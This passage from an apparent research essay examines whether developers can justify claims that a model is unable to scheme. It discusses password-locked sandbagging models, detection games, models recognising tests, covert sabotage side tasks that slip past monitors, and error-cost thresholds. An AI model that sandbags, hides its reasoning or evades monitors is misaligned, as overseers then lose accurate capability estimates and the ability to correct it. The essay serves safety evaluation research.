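Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" language models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password. They used each model's score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

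The researchers mainly used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But training on a subject they had never locked was not very effective.

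The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B itself but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own successful answers. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

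A developer testing for top human-level stealth may face the harder version of this problem, because it would need either demonstrations from exceptionally skilled people or a model that already succeeds often enough for training with rewards to work. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Their experiments covered only abilities that a prompt could bring out, so they do not show how much a model would gain from new tools.

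Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still uses a password-locked model, but adds a second model whose internal representations also change when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover.

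Another early experiment, in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), tested a way to detect hidden ability without demonstrations. Adding a small amount of random noise to a password-locked model raised its score on a multiple-choice test. When the prompts included the password, the noise produced no detectable improvement in any of five repetitions.

### Telling which models are sandbagging

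Recovering an ability from a model known to be hiding one is easier than working out which models are hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this with a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password was present. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, that could make them look suspicious.

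The second team had 160 person-hours to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. It read the models' answers, tried different prompts and examined their internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

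Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. One correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some harmless models, so a rise in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for an inability verdict, because a developer should not call a model incapable if it can scheme after one demonstration, whatever the reason for its earlier failures. If the model needed thousands of demonstrations, the developer would have to ask whether the training had revealed the ability or taught it.

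The demonstration helped only when it came from a task on which the models were sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues found the same for subjects they had not locked. A developer therefore can't train a model on harmless work and assume that any hidden ability to scheme will appear.

Two recoveries out of two are also weak evidence that the method is reliable. A method that works only a quarter of the time would recover both about 6% of the time. Taylor and colleagues made both sandbagging models from the same base model, and their tests had clear correct answers, unlike most scheming scenarios. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies a model that holds back on safety work, such as security reviews, where the overseer has no answer key.

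Current models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to reach particular scores on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

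Neither result shows that a model sandbags without encouragement. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. But underperforming unnoticed is a form of stealth, so Astra's result counts against a claim that the model lacks stealth, even if it has never sandbagged unprompted.

### Recognising a test

To measure how well models recognize tests, Li and colleagues collected 746 records of model conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

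Asking a model directly whether it is being tested should give an upper limit on how often it would recognise a test unprompted, if it answers honestly. Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested this assumption of honesty. They also found that using questions chosen for one model on another could reduce the second model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Both sandbagging and weak elicitation could therefore distort the measurement.

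Some models also mention tests without being asked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of runs at the lower of these two levels. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more such remarks in that model than in its recent predecessors, although one set of tests showed the opposite.

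These counts miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. They also don't show that recognizing a test lowered the model's score, because a model can recognize a test and still do its best. A high rate only makes it more plausible that the score understates what the model can do.

### When every test has the same weakness

Redwood Research argued in 2026 that combining evaluations that share a weakness gives little assurance. In the earlier example, if a single 10% chance of suppression applies to all ten suites, passing them all still leaves a 4.1% probability that the model is capable. Two suites with independent 10% chances would reduce the lower limit on that probability to 0.4%, because both causes of suppression would have to occur together. A developer would therefore learn more from adding one suite with a different weakness than from adding nine with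 the same one.

Apollo reached a similar conclusion about its own tests of Astra. The model mentioned being tested so often, and Apollo had so little time (three days), that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Those tests measured propensity, but the same doubt applies to capability tests if a model may hold back when it recognises them.

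One way developers respond is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received 53% fewer flags for seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When it left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Openly recognizing a test therefore does not explain the improvement. But the replay measured what Astra tends to do, so it provides little evidence about whether Astra could scheme.

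Another reply is that a sandbagging model would probably give itself away in its working text. Google DeepMind found no deliberate underperformance in Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. He says Anthropic's position is that a sandbagging model would probably reveal it at least some of the time. He doubts that this will remain true when it matters most. OpenAI's results give his doubt some support, since Astra's working text was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. OpenAI says it would be hard to tell intentional underperformance from inability using only the model's actions.

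Developers can also argue that consistent sandbagging is difficult. To fail a whole suite on purpose without being noticed, a model has to recognise the scenarios, choose believable mistakes and leave no trace of the decision. If it struggles with comparable tasks when it has no reason to hide anything, a developer can reasonably lower their estimate of the probability that it is sandbagging. This is a good argument for weak models, but OpenAI's own tests undercut it for Astra. It also doesn't address weak elicitation for any model.

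The best reply is to combine kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail together. A risk report from Anthropic gives evidence under seven headings that a model cannot undermine its alignment assessment. These include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage, and studies of its internal workings. The report separately considers whether sandbagging could distort estimates of the model's abilities.

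Redwood's objection applies to such a case only where the different kinds of evidence share a weakness. Measurements of internal activity, for instance, don't depend on the model's answers being honest. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, these measurements correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but also wrongly indicated it in harmless models. A developer could use such experiments to estimate how often each method fails, and whether two methods tend to fail on the same models.

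### Failing to act and choosing not to

A model that causes no harm in a test may be unable to cause it or may have chosen not to. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes the two. They took 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 phone apps and asked eight AI agents for the next action. In one example, a user wants to download a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. Stopping to ask the user is safe, and buying the subscription is unsafe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but the test counts this separately as a failure to do anything useful.

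The table shows four of the eight agents, scored on the 684 moments that the researchers could grade automatically.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe, when it took a relevant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

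AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, but it avoided harm in 90.5%, which makes it look as safe as the two leading models by that measure alone. Much of this apparent safety could disappear if a later version became better at reading screens and pressing buttons.

Across the eight agents, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with how often an agent took any relevant action (0.906) but only weakly with how often that action was safe (0.239). In a smaller test, withholding screenshots made the agents look safer because unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the average rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

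Elicitation affects these scores too. With a prompt that let agents proceed without asking when the user had already given enough authority, Claude's rate of doing nothing useful rose from 38.0% to 51.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 37.7% to 34.5%. Because these rates changed with the prompt, a developer could not treat any one of them as a fixed measure of a model's inability.

Another way to separate inability from good conduct is to test two versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5 in an evaluation of harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, which is evidence about its conduct but leaves its ability unknown. The evidence about ability came from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse and was still well below the capability needed to run a campaign autonomously.

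A test suite for scheming could combine the two designs by using a version of the model that is willing to try and recording the outcome of each run. It would need finer categories than the phone test, whose "nothing useful" category covers misread screens, badly formatted commands and unfamiliar apps. Under Harding and Sharadin's rule for counting failures, only runs in which the model attempted the scheme and failed would count as evidence that it is unable to scheme.

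## Should one pass-or-fail verdict cover the whole model?

After testing, a developer has hundreds of results from many contexts and usually has to decide only whether to release the model. A single verdict on whether the model can scheme makes that decision easier, but it discards most of the results. It can also be wrong in two ways, by passing a model that can scheme or failing one that cannot, and these errors differ greatly in the harm they cause.

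### The case for one verdict

Someone eventually has to approve or reject a release, and a list of twenty success rates does not determine which. Safety cases already use yes-or-no claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as "a true/false statement about a property of a particular object", and one of its examples is that a model cannot do some harmful thing.

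A verdict also lets the developer set the rule before seeing the results. Model A from the earlier example looks safe by its average and dangerous by its highest rate, so a developer who chooses the rule afterwards can probably find one that allows release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not specifying how often, or in what way, Claude Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model had dangerous goals.

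Outsiders can check a definite claim more easily than a page of mixed results. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers argued that behavioural tests alone could not justify Google DeepMind's verdict, that the verdict relied too much on human oversight, and that it covered only the product. Aviation and nuclear regulators also examine the organisation that makes a product. The reviewers still could not tell whether the verdict covered harm from honest mistakes, or from a scheming model combined with a malicious user. They also wanted the developer to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the verdict.

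### What one verdict hides

A developer can decide whether to release a model without reducing the evidence to pass or fail, just as an airline can cancel a flight because of a 40% chance of fog. The developer can also release the model with limits on who uses it, for which tasks and with which tools. To set those limits, it needs to know in which scenarios the model succeeded.

A single verdict can hide how much a model's performance varies with the conditions. Anthropic (2025) measured how well Claude Opus 4 could choose when to misbehave if overseers checked only some of its work. The model did extremely poorly in the conditions that Anthropic considered most like real deployment, but it was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work looked obviously different. A company whose monitored and unmonitored work does look different would not learn of that competence from a verdict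 of "cannot do it".

A single verdict also works only if everyone means the same thing by serious harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use Google DeepMind's verdict on behalf of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The outside reviewers had counted losses above $1 billion, among other things, as severe harm, but RobotCorp cannot accept a loss above $10 million or a single death. A model that is unable to cause severe harm by the reviewers' definition could still easily cause harm that RobotCorp cannot accept.

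### How certain a developer needs to be

A developer can make two errors. It can miss a capability that the model has, or it can raise a false alarm by treating an incapable model as capable. Let q be the probability, after testing, that the model has the capability. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed capability cost R. Then:

1. If the developer declares inability, it is wrong with probability q, so the expected cost is q × R.
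2. If it does not declare inability, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is 1 − q.
3. Declaring inability is the cheaper choice when q × R < 1 − q.
4. Solving for q gives q < 1/(1 + R).

| Cost of a missed capability, in false alarms (R) | Declare inability only if q is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

R depends on what would happen after each error. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and a wrongly cleared model has a 1% chance of causing it. A missed capability then costs $100 million on average. If a false alarm costs $1 million in unnecessary monitoring, R is 100.

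That 1% depends partly on a judgement about the model's goals, but an inability verdict is supposed to hold whatever the goals are. If a developer assumes that a capable model would certainly cause the disaster, R is 10,000 and the limit is 0.01%.

Cheap safeguards also raise R. In the first version of the example, R is 100 because monitoring costs $1 million, but it would be only 1 if the alternative to declaring inability were to scrap a model worth $100 million. This makes sense, because a developer has little reason to rely on a doubtful verdict when the alternative costs little.

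The developer and the public may also disagree about R, because the developer bears the losses from most false alarms, while other people would bear much of the harm from a missed capability. A company that counts only its own losses might set R at 10 and accept a 9% chance of being wrong, when the public would want R at 1,000. This possible disagreement is a good reason to publish R before testing.

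Using a scheme from the car industry, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case assessed three things that determine R, though they did not calculate R itself: how severe the harm could be, how many situations expose people to it, and whether anyone could intervene in time. They judged the potential harm severe and the chance of intervening uncertain. Exposure could be high if "internal deployment" included all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. All three point to a high R. Google DeepMind had published no such analysis.

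In the earlier example of a hidden common cause, the probability of capability never fell below 4.1%, no matter how many scenarios the model failed. That is low enough only if R is below about 23. At R = 100, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a common cause from 10% to about 2.3%.

A verdict on the whole model is harder to justify than one on a single deployment. It has to hold for the riskiest use, so it must be based on the highest R and the lowest limit. And q is at least as high for the whole model as for any one deployment, because a model that can scheme in even one context counts as able to scheme. A small, weak model might still meet the limit for every use, but a leading model with broad access to tools probably would not.

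### How R changes the scoring rule

A developer's choice of aggregation rule should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. Model A succeeds 20% of the time in one of twenty scenarios and never in the others, while model B succeeds 1% of the time in all twenty. Suppose the developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being like A, which is dangerous, and a 90% chance of being like B, whose scattered successes are harmless luck. The table gives the results of five rules with ten runs of each scenario. The last three columns show expected losses, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

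| Treat the model as capable if | Misses A | False alarm for B | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| its average is at least 3% | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.11 | 1.01 | 9.95 |
| it reaches 30% in any scenario | 67.8% | 0.2% | **0.07** | 0.68 | 6.78 |
| it reaches 20% in any scenario | 37.6% | 8.2% | 0.11 | **0.45** | 3.83 |
| it succeeds in any run | 10.7% | 86.6% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.85 |
| always, whatever the results | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |

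As R rises, the best cut-off falls. At R = 1 the developer should react only to three or more successes in ten, and at R = 10 to two or more. At R = 100, reacting to a single success is the best of the four rules that use the results, but ignoring the results and treating the model as capable is better still. Even if the model failed all 200 runs, there would be an 8% chance that it was like A, which is above the limit of about 1% at R = 100.

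The developer could fix this with more runs. With fifty runs of each scenario, a rule that tolerates up to three successes in any scenario would miss A only 0.6% of the time and wrongly flag B about 3% of the time. At R = 100, the expected loss would fall to 0.08. After a pass, the probability that the model was like A would be below 0.1%. So with enough runs, a worst-case rule does not have to treat every stray success as proof of capability. The calculation assumes that only two kinds of model exist, and it does not cover contexts outside the suite.

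The average can't separate models A and B at any R because both have a true average of 1%. When harm builds up over many successes, the average is the better measure, and B is as dangerous as A if all the scenarios are equally common. If a single success would be disastrous, R determines how much evidence a developer needs before dismissing the highest rate as luck.

### Four alternatives

| Alternative | What it needs | Where it fails |
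|---|---|---|
| A verdict limited to a named deployment | A fixed description of the model, its tools, its permissions and its oversight | The deployment changes, or the model gains access that nobody intended |
| A list of contexts where the model succeeded | Published results for each scenario | Readers may assume that unlisted contexts are safe |
| An estimated probability of harm | A defensible number for each step towards harm | The numbers may be guesses that look precise |
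| Inability as one supporting claim among several | Other evidence that does not depend on the inability claim | All the evidence may fail for the same reason |

Balesni and colleagues accept verdicts limited to a named deployment, but their worked example shows that even such a narrow claim can fail. They imagine an agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The model does well on most tests of visible scheming reasoning, and people don't always watch its reasoning while it works. Balesni and colleagues conclude that the developer could not claim that the model is unable to scheme, even in this one deployment. The developer then asks whether the agent is at least unable to do serious damage. That claim also fails, because the agent corrupts the data in about half of the simulated attempts.

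RobotCorp's safety case is more exact about the deployment. For three months, it covers one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the company has to check the agent again before letting it add code to products. A verdict this specific is easy to interpret, but each customer needs a separate one, which Barrett and colleagues describe as a major structural problem for a technology with millions of deployers.

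They also argue that Google DeepMind's verdict already had a limit of this kind. It assumed that the company's own staff and procedures were overseeing the model, and a customer who obtains the model does not get that oversight. In their view, what Google DeepMind called an inability case was a case about control.

Limits on access may also weaken as models improve. Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous system could acquire tools or access that its deployer never meant to give it. A verdict that relies on the model lacking a certain tool therefore holds only as long as the model is kept from getting that tool.

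**A list of successes.** A customer can compare a list of contexts with its own plans, which it can't do with a verdict. Such a list would have preserved Anthropic's finding about monitored and unmonitored work. It also requires few assumptions, but it does not estimate the risk in contexts the developer did not test. If the list describes scenarios in detail, later models may learn about them in training, and the tests will reveal less. A general description of each context, with its success rate and number of runs, would avoid most of that problem.

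RobotCorp's safety case starts from a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of harm over three months. The team gave half of that to harm involving human malice and half to harm without it. It then split the second half equally between scheming and mistakes, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Nobody had derived the original 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident the team could be in it, which Barrett and colleagues list as an open problem. Anthropic avoided such a figure in its 2025 report because its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

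A developer who gives a verdict needs an estimate of q even if it publishes no number, because the error-cost rule compares q with a limit. A rough range can be enough. If the developer believes that q is between 0.5% and 5%, it can declare inability when R is below 19 and should not when R is above 199. If R is between those values, the developer needs a more precise estimate of q to decide.

### Anthropic's claim about deception

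Anthropic used the fourth alternative in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses whether Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. The company made three general claims about the model: it was unreliable on very complex tasks, it was bad at deception on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. According to the second claim, Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or avoid leaving other evidence on complex tasks, even if testers told it to try.

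Anthropic gave three reasons for this claim. Earlier, similar models had not managed complex sabotage without leaving clear evidence. Opus 4 also made too many errors on long tasks to be likely to succeed unnoticed. The third reason was a set of targeted tests:

- SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 used extended thinking (a longer stretch of written reasoning), it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was harder to catch.
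- A second test measures whether a model can deliberately do worse at machine learning research without a weaker monitor noticing. Opus 4 was about as good at this as Sonnet 3.7. Its work was generally either sabotaged obviously enough for the monitor to catch it often or simply adequate.
- The third test is the one in which overseers check only some of the model's work.

Anthropic said it was not highly confident in its elicitation on any of the three, and thought it plausible that better prompts would noticeably raise the scores. That doubt could have been enough to block a single pass-or-fail verdict, but here it weakened one of several grounds for the conclusion. Anthropic considered the general claims insufficient on their own and examined nine routes to catastrophe separately. For each, it assessed how much reassurance the model's limited abilities, its goals, monitoring and other factors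 provided. It found the evidence much more reassuring about long schemes that require reliable concealment than about one-off actions, and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. The report was a pilot, and the company's release rules did not yet depend on it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion and "mostly" agreed with the claim about deception. A minor issue was that Anthropic had not specified which tasks counted as complex. METR suggested defining them by length, so that the claim would rule out concealment on tasks longer than a stated time. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR doubted that the claim about deception covered simple thoughts, such as recognising a test or having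 a misaligned goal, which a model might not need to write down. It thought Opus 4 was unlikely to do significant hidden reasoning of this kind.

METR's criticism also affects the rest of the argument, because Anthropic used the claim about deception as a reason to trust its monitoring and its assessment of the model's goals. If the model could hide more than Anthropic thought, both would be less reliable, and METR thought some of the conclusions about them might be overconfident. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being able to cover its tracks, and that monitoring misses 1% of schemes. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% chance that the model has this ability and monitoring misses a given scheme. But if monitoring would miss 30% of the schemes of a model that can cover its tracks, the correct figure is 6%.

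### What became of the claim in 2026

In its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the claim with two narrower ones. The first is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. The second is that its limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring are in place. The first claim depends on the quality of that assessment and the second on those safeguards, so neither is a general claim that the model can't hide what it has done.

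The test results help explain the change. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when instructed to. It called this concerning but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic treated one SHADE-Arena result as a rough upper limit because the model could reason in a completely hidden space. But METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR was somewhat reassured, but also became slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

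METR marked its agreement with the first new claim as "uncertain". It thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios in the assessment. It had also seen mild misbehaviour elsewhere, which the assessment had missed. METR accepted the second claim but found little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, and the tests of concealment had not used strong elicitation methods such as further training.

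METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence could not have supported a verdict before release.

Anthropic also limited which models its conclusions apply to. Its wider risk report of February 2026 covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so a stronger model needs a new argument.

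### Should developers drop the inability argument?

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues wrote that there was "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" from RobotCorp's safety case. That case has three branches. The first is Google DeepMind's argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme. The others rely on physical limits built into the robots and on checks of the code. The team gives four main reasons for removing the first:

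1. It has too many unanswered doubts. Of the 18 defeaters that the team lists, 11 concern inability, and many of these would be fatal if the case relied on inability alone.
2. The evidence is weak. The team takes this judgement from the outside review, in which Barrett and Bloomfield both took part.
3. Keeping the branch makes the case inconsistent, because other parts of the case describe the same argument as flawed.
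4. Inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. The team cites the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The third reason is convincing for RobotCorp. If the inability branch contributes nothing to the claimed 1 in 40,000, removing it leaves that figure unchanged. If it does contribute, the company is relying on an argument that its own team rejects.

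The first two reasons are less decisive than they appear. The team rated three of the 11 doubts about inability as high in severity, but also two of the four doubts about control. And although the evidence for inability is weak, the team had not yet gathered any evidence for the checks on code. RobotCorp is also imaginary, and by the end of the exercise its managers were deciding only whether to pay for more work on the safeguards. The trial therefore shows that one company could plan a case that doesn't rely on inability, but not that the case would succeed.

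The fourth reason is a forecast, and recent results support it for leading models, but developers still have reason to test for the ability to scheme. RobotCorp's checks have to work against an agent of a stated strength, which the team assumes can write code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. A company needs capability tests to justify such an assumption, and Barrett and colleagues ask developers to publish results in a form that customers can use for this purpose. Scores that are too weak to prove that a model cannot scheme can still show how strong the safeguards need to be. An approximate result with a generous margin is more useful for this than a pass-or-fail verdict, which gives very little information.

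The new case still includes some inability claims. The team assumes that the agent cannot alter the system that checks its code or the records of where the code came from. This claim is about permissions, so engineers can verify much of it without measuring how capable the model is. Barrett and colleagues also say that an inability case that assumes no oversight at all would be very useful to customers if a developer could produce it.

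Inability verdicts also remain useful for weaker models that supervise stronger ones. In the worked example by Balesni and colleagues, the developer has given up on such a verdict for the main agent but relies on one for the monitor. It first chooses a monitor it can trust because that model fails the tests for visible scheming reasoning. However, the weaker model often misses subtle scheming by the stronger one, so the developer replaces it with a more capable monitor that it cannot assume is unable to scheme.
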